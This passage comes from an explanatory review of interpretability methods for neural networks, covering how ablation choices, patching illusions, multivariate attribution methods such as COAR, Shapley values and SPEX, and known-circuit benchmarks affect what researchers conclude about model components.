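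The type of ablation matters in a small transformer that runs a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy from another input, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential.

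Three search algorithms that relied on resample ablation, or approximations to it, seemed to make mistakes when earlier researchers scored them against the zero-ablation circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to ablate connections and scored all three against the resample-ablation circuit instead. All three recovered it perfectly. The two circuits are correct answers to different questions, and the apparent mistakes came from comparing one with the other.

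The same applies to the Mary and John example, because zero ablation also removes whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation doesn't. Miller and colleagues therefore conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluates circuits by replacing excluded connections with activations from a corrupted prompt. With mean ablation instead, its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that withstood a change of ablation type generally kept most of the network's connections, which suggests that sensitivity grows with the amount ablated.

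The type of ablation can also determine whether a small effect appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted for rare or common words worked slightly better on the group they were extracted for. This advantage was statistically significant in all five Pythia models with resample ablation and in none with mean ablation. With zero ablation it vanished, and in two models its direction reversed. They conclude that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from specialised circuits. Zero ablation is a weak test of this, though, because accuracy in the larger models fell almost to zero, which left little room for a difference to show.

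Other findings have held up across types of ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model shown examples in which every sum is one too high. Ablating selected heads removed the off-by-one answers and restored ordinary addition on every test, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value matched to each example. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares circuits found in the protein model ESM-3 using four kinds of counterfactual sequence, and reports that the choice of sequence affected the circuits' size more than the mechanism they revealed. Large effects seem more likely to persist under a change of ablation type than small differences between circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to try a range of corrupted prompts.

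### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed a common scale for these replacements. They gave models pairs of statements that differed in one fact, so that one was true and the other false, and asked for a verdict. Suppose a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Its midpoint and contrast are

m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

and replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

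λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 moves it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value.

Take activations of 4 and 0. The midpoint is 2, and on the first statement the contrast is −4. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 2/(−4) = −1, a complete swap to the opposite class. On the partner statement the contrast is +4, so the dose is +1 and nothing changes. With a second pair of activations, 5 and 4, the average over all four statements is 3.25, and the doses are:

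| Activation | Partner's activation | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1 | +0.625 |
| 0 | 4 | +1 | −0.625 |
| 5 | 4 | −9 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | +9 | +2.5 |

The mean-ablation doses average zero, but no statement receives a dose of zero. In the models, these doses reached 5.1 in size. Resample ablation with statements from the same task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the random statement belongs to the same class as the original. The researcher doesn't choose the dose in any of these methods.

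A large dose doesn't always change the activation by much, because doses are scaled relative to the pair's contrast. The dose of −9 moves the activation by 5 units, only slightly more than the 4 units for the dose of −1.

### Is self-repair a counterweight?

Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to study how later parts of a model respond to an ablation. They worked with Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They then measured how much single neurons and similar units (directions) contributed while the core received different doses:

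1. Set the core to dose λ on a statement, and record how strongly the model favours the right verdict.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same dose, and store the later direction's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with the core still at dose λ, but give the later direction the stored activation.
4. Subtract the new result from the first. The difference is the direction's contribution at that dose.

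They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own contribution + gain × dose

Suppose a direction's own contribution is 1 and its gain is −3. In the intact model, where the dose is +1, the direction contributes −2, which works against the right verdict. It contributes 1 at dose 0 and 4 at dose −1. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

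Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. To check whether the responses were straight, a line was fitted to each one at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

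On this account, other components counteract the core components even in the intact model, and ablating the core reduces that opposition. The apparent self-repair is then a fixed response to a weaker signal, and no component switches on to take over. If so, an ablation study's estimate of self-repair depends partly on how much the ablation weakens the signal, an amount nobody chose.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small, using two of the Name Movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, all with negative gains. A head known to suppress the predicted name had by far the largest gain in magnitude, −0.886, while the other six ranged from −0.018 to −0.127. Of the remaining three heads, two barely responded, and the third had a curved response that became nearly straight when they dosed the main suppressing head along with the core.

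A head can have a negative gain without opposing the right answer in the intact model. For example, a head with an own contribution of 1 and a gain of −1 contributes 0 at dose +1 and 2 at dose −1, as a dormant backup might. One of the seven GPT-2 heads is the third Name Mover, which normally promotes the right name. The label "counterweight" therefore covers heads with different roles. The evidence that a head already opposes the right answer is stronger where the researchers measured a negative contribution in the intact model.

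The line also holds only for doses between +1 and −1. Beyond −1 the responses level off, so the line can't predict the effect of an ablation that lands at −9. Mean ablation put one of the core Name Movers outside this range in 40% of sentence pairs and the other in 8%. The main study covered one true-or-false task with one answer position, and the researchers selected directions whose weights had a readable link to words for truth or falsehood. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that switch on only after an ablation, which conditional co-ablation is meant to find.

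### Patches that suffice and ablations that do nothing

Patching a component and zero-ablating it can have different effects on a score even when no other component compensates. If the component affects the score in proportion to its activation a, with weight β, replacing a with v changes the score by β(v − a). Patching takes v from another input, so its effect depends on the difference between the activations on the two inputs. Zero ablation sets v to zero, so its effect depends only on the original activation. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that neither effect bounds the other.

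Suppose a model answers "A" when its score is positive and "B" when it is negative. The score is the sum of three components' activations plus 0.5. Each activation is 1 on an input whose correct answer is A and −0.5 on one whose correct answer is B, so the scores are 3.5 and −1. Patching any one component from the first input into the second raises the score from −1 to 0.5 and flips the answer. Setting any one component to zero on the second input raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Each component is sufficient by the first test and unnecessary by the second, although their contributions just add up. A researcher who measured the change in score instead of counting flipped answers would see an effect in both tests, 1.5 from patching and 0.5 from zeroing.

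Removing all three components leaves both inputs with a score of 0.5, so the model answers A to both and gets one wrong. Khemais calls the ideal form of this result a collapse, in which both inputs end up at exactly the average of their original scores. This happens if and only if the removed components account for the whole difference between the inputs and their total contributions to the two inputs are equal and opposite. The example meets the first condition but not the second, because the contributions are 3 and −1.5.

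Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that look up a value by its key. A marker tells the model whether the displayed key is literal or encoded. Patching one MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the weights that feed it left 57% of answers correct. In another network, ablating one head made the model decode literal keys in 93% of test cases. Also ablating the MLP in the same layer reversed the head's apparent role, and the model read encoded keys literally in 97.7% of cases.

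The theory treats components as independent, but ablating a head also changes the input to the MLP in its layer. Across 39 ablations, the theory's predictions grew less accurate as this neglected effect increased (a rank correlation of −0.83). In the first 14 ablations, a clean threshold seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but it failed on the other 25, and Khemais withdrew the claim. Both conditions were met closely enough to guarantee a collapse in only 10% of cases, but the models collapsed in 44.5%.

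### Patching a dormant pathway

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation, in the hope of isolating a single piece of information. With v a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

b + [(a − b) · v] v

where a is the activation on the input that supplies the information and b is the activation on the input that receives it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

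Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant because it is always zero, so only the third carries the signal. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along a direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, exactly as if the input were 5, even though the third unit hasn't changed. Replacing the first two units in full would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

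Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. It seemed to encode the order of the names in the Mary and John task, although that layer contributes very little to the task. They also found one for factual recall, and argue that an edit can activate a dormant pathway in the same way. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them. To check for this problem, Makelov and colleagues patch along only the part of the direction that changes the output of the next set of weights. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch probably relied on a dormant pathway.

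In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this check can reject a valid explanation. In the copying network, the third unit is the right place to patch. Patching along that unit's full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along only the readable part raises it to 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears.

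This result depends on the length of the vector. The readable part is about 0.45 long, and Wu and colleagues used it without rescaling. Rescaling it to 1 brings the output back to 5, so the valid direction passes the check. The suspicious direction then passes too, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden units. The check can't separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the objection. The check's failure doesn't show that the dormant pathway is harmless, since you can still see that the first two units normally do nothing by patching them in full.

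Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. Patches in the MLP layers produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues measured how far the patches reduced the logit difference, which can fall a long way without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. The two groups disagree partly about what patching can establish. A successful patch shows that the direction can control the output, but a claim about normal operation needs evidence that the model uses that direction without the patch.

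Researchers still dispute how often dormant pathways mislead them in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. A successful patch is weaker evidence of how the network normally works when researchers had more freedom in searching for the direction.

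## Which multivariate methods exist for networks, and what do they recover?

Ablating one component at a time misses components that have backups, and a network with thousands of components has too many combinations to test them all. Multivariate methods therefore disturb many components in the same run, and use a sample of runs or a guided search to work out which ones matter.

### Random ablations and one linear model

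The closest counterpart of multivariate lesion mapping is component attribution via regression (COAR), which Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024. For a single input, such as one photograph, it works as follows:

1. Pick a fixed share of the components at random, set their weights to zero, and record the output.
2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random masks.
3. Fit one linear regression that predicts the output from the mask.

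With mᵢ equal to 1 if component i is intact and 0 if not, the model is

predicted output = b + Σ wᵢmᵢ

The regression chooses b and the weights wᵢ to minimise

Σ (recorded output − predicted output)²

over all the runs. The weight wᵢ is the component's score. It estimates how far the output falls when component i is missing, whatever else is missing with it. For image classifiers, the output is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any other class.

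Shah and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers. Two are convolutional networks, whose components are filters that each detect a small pattern anywhere in the image. The third is a transformer, whose components are single rows of its weight matrices.

| Network | Components | Share ablated per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
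| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

They then drew new random masks and compared the predicted outputs with the real ones. For ResNet-50 with 5% of its filters ablated, COAR's average correlation was 0.65. Adding up the effects of one-at-a-time ablations gave 0.34, the best of four alternatives. For ResNet-18, COAR's correlation was 0.74 when the masks ablated 10% of the filters and 0.68 when they ablated 15%.

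Ablating each filter of ResNet-50 separately takes 22,720 runs. COAR still did better with 20,000, a fifth of its usual number, so extra computing doesn't explain its advantage. With fewer runs than weights to estimate, the fit also needs a rule for choosing among solutions, such as the lasso's penalty.

The test favours COAR, because the new masks were of the same kind as the ones used to fit it. Ablating one filter at a time measures what an otherwise intact network loses, and there is little reason to expect those losses to add up correctly when 1,136 filters are removed together. The correlation of 0.34 is evidence that separate effects predict large joint ablations poorly, but they may still be accurate for the intact network. A correlation of 0.65 also leaves more than half of the variation in the output unexplained.

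Choosing which components to ablate by their scores tests those scores harder than ablating components at random. Shah and colleagues used scores to look for filters in ResNet-50 that mattered more for pictures of chain-link fences than for other pictures. Ablating eight of these filters cut accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact. So at least some individual scores identify filters with a specific role.

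### Why random masks separate components

In a random mask, unlike a stroke lesion, knowing that one component is missing tells you almost nothing about the rest. If every run ablates the same number of components out of n, the correlation between any two entries of the mask is

−1/(n − 1)

For ResNet-18 that is about −0.0004, so the variance inflation factor is close to 1, compared with 5.4 for place B in the 100-patient example.

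Suppose an experimenter could damage A1, A2 and B in that example independently, each with a probability of one half. Everyone with damage to A1 would have the deficit, compared with half of those without it, so A1 would score 50 points. A2 would score the same. The deficit rate would be 75% with or without damage to B, so B would score zero. Small correlations would still arise by chance in a limited number of runs, but they would shrink with more runs.

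Accurate prediction is also better evidence of causation here than in the stroke example, where damage to B could predict the deficit without causing it. With independent masks, ablation of an irrelevant component isn't correlated with ablation of the relevant ones, so it doesn't predict the outcome.

The score still depends on the share of components ablated. In the invented four-component network, P and Q back each other up, and each has a score of 2q when masks ablate a share q of the components. Shah and colleagues saw a similar dependence in ResNet-50. Scores fitted with 5% of the filters ablated better predicted the effects of small ablations, while scores fitted with 10% ablated better predicted the effects of large ones.

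Random masks also put the network into states that never occur in normal use. A typical run on the image transformer zeroes 4,147 rows of weights at once. Ablating 15% of the components lowered accuracy considerably in the two convolutional networks, though not in the transformer, so Shah and colleagues ablated a smaller share of components to keep the ablated networks similar to the original. The replacement value may matter less, since halving the filters' activations in ResNet-18 gave scores close to those from zeroing them.

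A third limit comes from fitting a straight line to a system that isn't linear. Take two components and masks that ablate each with a probability of one half. At an OR gate the output is 2 if either component is intact, and at an AND gate it is 2 only if both are:

| Intact components | OR gate: output | OR gate: prediction | AND gate: output | AND gate: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
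| one | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The regression gives both components a score of 1 for either gate, and its predictions correlate with the outputs at 0.82. A researcher could therefore find a high correlation without knowing whether one component can substitute for the other or both are required.

### Scores for language and vision-language models

Shah and colleagues also fitted the method to two language models. They split GPT-2 into 64,512 weight vectors and measured how well it predicted the words of short synthetic stories. With 2.5% of the vectors ablated, the method's estimates of the model's output correlated with the real output at 0.85. For Phi-2, which answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, they used 55,552 blocks of ten vectors each, and the correlation was 0.66. GPT-2's output was averaged over all the words in a story, which probably made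 it easier to estimate than a single answer.

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to find the heads that carry information from a picture to the text. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. To ablate a head, they replaced the keys and values it reads from the picture with averages from other pictures, so the head could still process the text.

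Ablating one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B found little, since in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the right answer's logit. The researchers then ablated 75% of the heads in each of 10,000 runs per picture and fitted a linear model. On sets of ablated heads left out of the fitting, the linear model explained more than 77% of the variation on average in every network tested. Rewording the question in nine ways barely changed the scores, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to the originals (1 would mean identical proportions).

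To check the ranking, the researchers ablated every head, then restored heads in order of their regression scores until the logit reached 80% of its normal value. This took fewer heads than restoring them in order of one-at-a-time ablation scores, in order of attention to the picture, or at random. The test suits the regression, because its scores were fitted with most heads ablated. But the regression also did best in the reverse test, which ablated the top heads of an intact model until the logit fell below 20%.

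The reverse test required many more heads, and the gap widened in larger models. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models contain more redundant heads. Gupta and colleagues' results for Pythia partly support this. Many more heads produced backup responses in the largest model, but those responses restored less of the loss.

Kim and colleagues ablated between 12.5% and 87.5% of the heads and found that the scores identified important heads more efficiently above 50%. Shah and colleagues had ablated 10% or less. For backups like P and Q, the score 2q is 0.1 when masks ablate 5% of the components and 1.5 when they ablate 75%. Ablating a high share therefore exposes redundancy well, but the resulting scores measure effects in a model that has lost most of its heads.

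### Averaging over every share with Shapley values

Lesion researchers use the Shapley value to divide credit among brain areas. It doesn't require picking a share, because it averages a component's random-mask effect over every share from 0 to 1. P's effect at share q is 2q, which averages to 1 over that range, so P's Shapley value is 1.

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, and demonstrated it on a model of a neurophysiological system and on data from brain areas that researchers had temporarily deactivated. Zavaglia and colleagues tested it on simulated strokes twenty years later. Early versions of the method required at least approximate knowledge of the network's performance, according to *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley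 value*, which deals with networks that control evolved agents.

For larger networks, researchers estimate the value by ablating the components one after another in a sample of random orders. Each order takes about one run per component.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) reduced the computation needed for image classifiers in two ways. They stopped working through an order of filter removals once the network's performance had fallen to almost nothing, because later removals could hardly lower it further. They also stopped sampling a filter once they could tell whether it belonged in the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters, this reduced the samples needed per filter from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 in most cases. Without early stopping, even 1,000 samples per filter would take nearly 3 million runs.

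Ghorbani and Zou then ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 by Shapley value, replacing each ablated filter's output with its average. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. They also ranked filters for four single classes, such as zebras, and found that removing the top filters by Shapley value hurt performance on the class more than removing those ranked highest by one-at-a-time ablation. As with COAR, the test removes many filters together, which suits a joint measure.

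### What single ablations missed

Researchers can measure directly what single ablations miss in a simulation of yeast, which is not a neural network but lets them disable any combination of parts. In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (2008), Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues disabled combinations of 619 genes in a model of yeast metabolism and calculated how well the yeast could still grow. Disabling genes one at a time implicated 131 of them, while Shapley analysis found 215 with a statistically significant contribution. They estimated that single knockouts missed at least 33% of the contributing genes.

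Most of the missed genes mattered little for growth. The 101 genes whose individual loss was fatal accounted for about 95% of the total contribution. Single knockouts did much worse when Deutscher and colleagues measured the production of individual substances, such as one amino acid. For some of these, single knockouts revealed only 20% of the contributing genes, and these accounted for 40% of the total contribution. Growth requires all the substances, so losing a single gene is often enough to stop it, whereas the pathways to a single substance have more backups. Single ablations in neural networks may similarly work well for a broad measure such as overall loss and poorly for a specific ability.

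The single-knockout scores also differed from the Shapley values by 45% on average. Deutscher and colleagues treat this difference as error, but part of it arises because the two scores measure different things. The missed genes are stronger evidence of error, because they do affect growth in some conditions.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a large language model, Mixtral 8x7B. Each of the model's 32 layers contains eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and uses two of them for each token. The researchers scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. They sampled 1,000 ablation orders, which required about 256,000 ablations and took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

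Removing one expert in the first layer reduced average accuracy, normally 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the researchers had not used for scoring, the model normally got about 65% right. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 14%, about as much as removing a single top expert. Removing the top 40 experts reduced accuracy to zero.

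The scores clearly carried over to new problems, but the nine days of computing may have added little, because a single ablation would have been enough to find the most important expert.

### Pairs that the Shapley value hides

A Shapley value can miss an effect that a single ablation finds. As an example of the interactions their formula takes into account, Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that help only if both are present or both are absent, and do harm if just one is present. Suppose the network scores 2 with both neurons or neither, and 0 with only one. Ablating either neuron alone lowers the score by 2. But adding a neuron lowers the score by 2 if the other is absent and raises it by 2 if the other is present. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so it is 0 for each neuron.

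Masks that ablate half the components also give each neuron a score of 0, while masks that ablate 10% give each a score of 1.6. Such pairs may exist in real models, since two heads can write opposite values that cancel. A component that scores zero in a Shapley analysis could therefore still matter in the intact network.

Measures that require no ablation take much less compute, but they can be poor substitutes. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) used Shapley analysis to follow each neuron's contribution over time in a small recurrent network that predicts a chaotic signal. One neuron's activity barely fluctuated, but the neuron contributed a great deal to the output because later steps amplified its effect. In small digit classifiers with about 50 hidden neurons, trained without a penalty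 on large weights, Dixit and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of a neuron's weights and its Shapley value. Kim and colleagues found that the heads that attend most to a picture do not necessarily contribute the most.

### Estimating interactions from few runs

To distinguish backups from components that depend on each other, a model of the output needs separate terms for groups. With M as the set of ablated components, any output can be written exactly as

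f(M) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|M ∩ T|

where the sum covers every possible set T, including the empty one, and |M ∩ T| is the number of members of T that the run ablates. Each term keeps its sign when that number is even and flips when it is odd. This is a Fourier transform for functions of on-off switches, and the coefficient F(T) measures how much the members of T matter as a group.

For the OR gate in the table above, F is 1.5 for the empty set, 0.5 for each component and −0.5 for the pair. For the AND gate, all four coefficients are 0.5. The sign of the pair's coefficient distinguishes the two gates, which COAR and the Shapley value could not do.

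With n components there are 2ⁿ coefficients, one for each group of components, but most may be close to zero. In *SPEX* (2025), Kang, Butler and colleagues exploit this by basing the masks on an error-correcting code, which is normally used to locate damaged bits in a digital message, instead of drawing them independently. Each large coefficient then leaves a pattern in the outputs that an algorithm can use to identify the components in its group. With 100 features, finding interactions among up to five takes roughly 20,000 runs, although there are about 79 million such groups.

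Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on parts of a model's input, such as words or sentences, not on its internal components. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, while SPEX gives a positive score only to the pair. For long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that don't account for interactions.

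A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many runs. It relies on the observation that when a large group of features matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. The method masks random sets of features and trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs, with each small tree correcting the errors of the ones before it. It then extracts the coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest, about 200 in the main examples.

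The assumption holds for redundant components. When any one of three heads is enough for a score of 3, the coefficients for each head, each pair and the trio all have a size of 0.375. The assumption fails for the cancelling pair of neurons, which has a large coefficient for the pair and zero for each neuron. A decision tree splits its data on one component at a time, and neither neuron is useful as the first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse when interactions lack this nested structure.

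They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B as it answered multiple-choice questions on US history. Working with three neighbouring layers at a time, they set random groups of heads to zero and recorded accuracy. They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to remove, and tested the pruned network on other questions. At every level of pruning they reported, Llama stayed more accurate than when they chose the heads using a lasso without interactions or took the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers.

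These results suggest that interactions matter for deciding which heads can be removed from a network with little harm. They don't confirm that each reported interaction is real, because a fitted model can identify good sets to remove even if some of its coefficients are wrong. Since all the other layers stayed intact, the experiment also couldn't detect heads in distant parts of the network that compensate for each other.

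### Learning a mask for a whole circuit

Regression and Shapley analysis score components and leave the researcher to assemble a circuit from them. A learned mask searches for the circuit directly. Each component gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

mᵢ × original + (1 − mᵢ) × replacement

Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

difference from the full model's output + λ Σ mᵢ

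The first term rewards faithfulness, and the second pushes each number towards zero unless the component is worth keeping. At the end, the researcher rounds the numbers to 0 or 1. The network's weights don't change.

In the four-component network, the alternative circuits P–R and Q–R each have a penalty of 2λ. Keeping P, Q and R raises the penalty to 3λ with no benefit. Training will therefore tend to drop one of the backups, and the starting values may determine which one, much as small changes in the sample determined which brain regions the lasso kept.

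The masks tried during training are also far from independent, because the search ablates more and more of the same components together as it proceeds. Whether a component seems worth keeping therefore depends on what the search has already dropped. A learned mask can show that a small set of components is enough to produce a behaviour under the chosen type of ablation, but not that the remaining components do nothing in the full model. Conditional co-ablation is a better choice for finding backup components, provided the researcher already knows some of the primary ones.

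### Comparing costs and failures

| Method | Question answered | Runs | Treatment of interactions | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time ablation | What does the intact network lose without this component? | One per component | Ignores them | Misses backups |
| COAR | What does this component add when a fixed share of components is missing? | 50,000 to 200,000 for 2,306 to 82,944 components | Averages them into single scores | Scores change with the share; AND and OR gates look alike |
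| Shapley analysis | What does it add, averaged over every share? | About 256,000 for 256 experts | Divides them equally among the components involved | Gives cancelling pairs a score of zero; high cost |
| SPEX | Which groups matter together? | About 20,000 for 100 features | Estimates the largest ones | Needs most interactions to be negligible |
| ProxySPEX | Which groups matter together? | About a tenth of SPEX's | Estimates the largest ones | Does worse when a group matters but its subsets don't |
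| Learned mask | Which small set is enough on its own? | One training process per circuit | Takes them into account without reporting them | Drops backups; can settle on different circuits |

The number of runs only roughly indicates how much compute a method needs, because a run may involve one photograph or a whole set of test questions. Kim and colleagues needed 0.81 hours on one graphics processor for each picture, or about 160 hours for 200 pictures. The compute needed also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Mixtral has tens of billions of parameters, but Dixit and colleagues could sample orderings of its experts because there are only 256.

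Few studies have applied these methods to the internal components of language models, and most of those have used large units or examined a few layers at a time. In the language-model studies described here, the researchers did not know in advance which components produced the behaviour, so they judged their scores by how well the scores predicted the effects of new ablations, or by how much performance fell when they removed the top-ranked components.

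## How can an ablation map be checked against the truth?

The most direct way to test a mapping method is to try it on a system people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers know what every part of the chip does, and a simulator reproduces the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors.

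Jonas and Kording disabled single transistors in a processor and checked whether it could still start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they carry out simple operations such as addition and are not specialised for any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call the apparent finding of Donkey Kong transistors "grossly misleading".

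The measurements were correct, since each run disabled a single transistor and the games did stop. But a game stopping without a transistor doesn't show what that transistor is for, and more runs would not change this. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation. Narrow tasks, such as choosing between Mary and John, are closer to that ideal, though a head that matters for the task may have a more general function.

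### Transformers with a known circuit

Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which heads and MLP layers carry out each step. These transformers are unrealistic, since most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more natural networks to run the same programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component and trained the network until it met three conditions:

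1. The undisturbed network gives the right output.
2. Patching an assigned component with its activation on another input changes the output exactly as the same change to that step would change the program's output.
3. Patching any other component leaves the output unchanged.

An earlier training method left out the third condition, and components outside the intended circuit ended up affecting the output.

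The collection contains 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified Mary and John circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods by how well they ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC, which selects connections by intervening on them, clearly did better than a learned mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC. These networks have unusually small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained, so gradient-based methods may do better in ordinary models.

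Even here, the true circuit depends on the type of ablation. With mean ablation, only components inside the circuit had an effect, but with zero ablation, some outside it did too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The training conditions offer a simple explanation, because they allow an unassigned component to add a constant to the output. Zeroing removes that constant, but patching does not.

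The networks also probably lack backups, which are one of the main difficulties in ordinary models. Under the second condition, the output must follow whatever value an assigned component receives, so training penalises any backup that restores the original answer. A method that misses backups could therefore still score well. The networks are also very small, and each performs only one task, so Gupta and colleagues treat them as a minimum standard. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large model, but success on them is much weaker evidence that a method will work on one.

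### Planting a cause

Mah and colleagues measured displacement in stroke maps by pairing real lesions with invented deficits whose cause they knew. A similar test for networks could work as follows:

1. Take an ordinary trained model and retrain one component, with all other weights fixed, to produce a new behaviour, such as a particular word after a rare marker.
2. Map the behaviour with the method under test, as if its source were unknown.
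3. Record how many layers separate the planted component from the place the map identifies, and in which direction.
4. Repeat with components throughout the model.

Keeping the rest of the model fixed would preserve its backup components and normalisation, just as the stroke simulations preserved the layout of the arteries. A structured confound would show up as errors in a consistent direction.

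Suppose a model has 12 layers, the planted cause is in one of them, and the researcher ablates every window of five adjacent layers. Ablating any window that includes the cause removes the behaviour, and the map marks that window's middle layer. The estimated location of the cause is the average of the marked layers. If the cause is in layer 6, the map marks layers 4 to 8, and the estimate is correct. If it is in layer 2, only the windows centred on layers 3 and 4 include it, so the estimate is 3.5. For a cause in layer 11, the estimate is 9.5. Every error is towards the middle of the network, and testing more prompts would not reduce it.

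No published study seems to have measured displacement in a network this way. The comparisons on networks with known circuits show how well a method ranks the true connections, but not whether its mistakes occur more often in particular layers. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) also starts from a known truth, a random process that the experimenters specify exactly, but it tests descriptions of a model's internal states, not where a cause is located.

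### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare because changing the ablation type can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods (*CircuitKIT*, 2026). *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that fixes the prompts, the replacement activations and the scoring. Its circuit section covers four tasks (choosing a name, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions) and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

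Each method ranks a model's connections. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on, patches the rest with counterfactual activations, and calculates

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is a logit difference, and "empty" means that every connection is patched. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, as with the score for a single patch.

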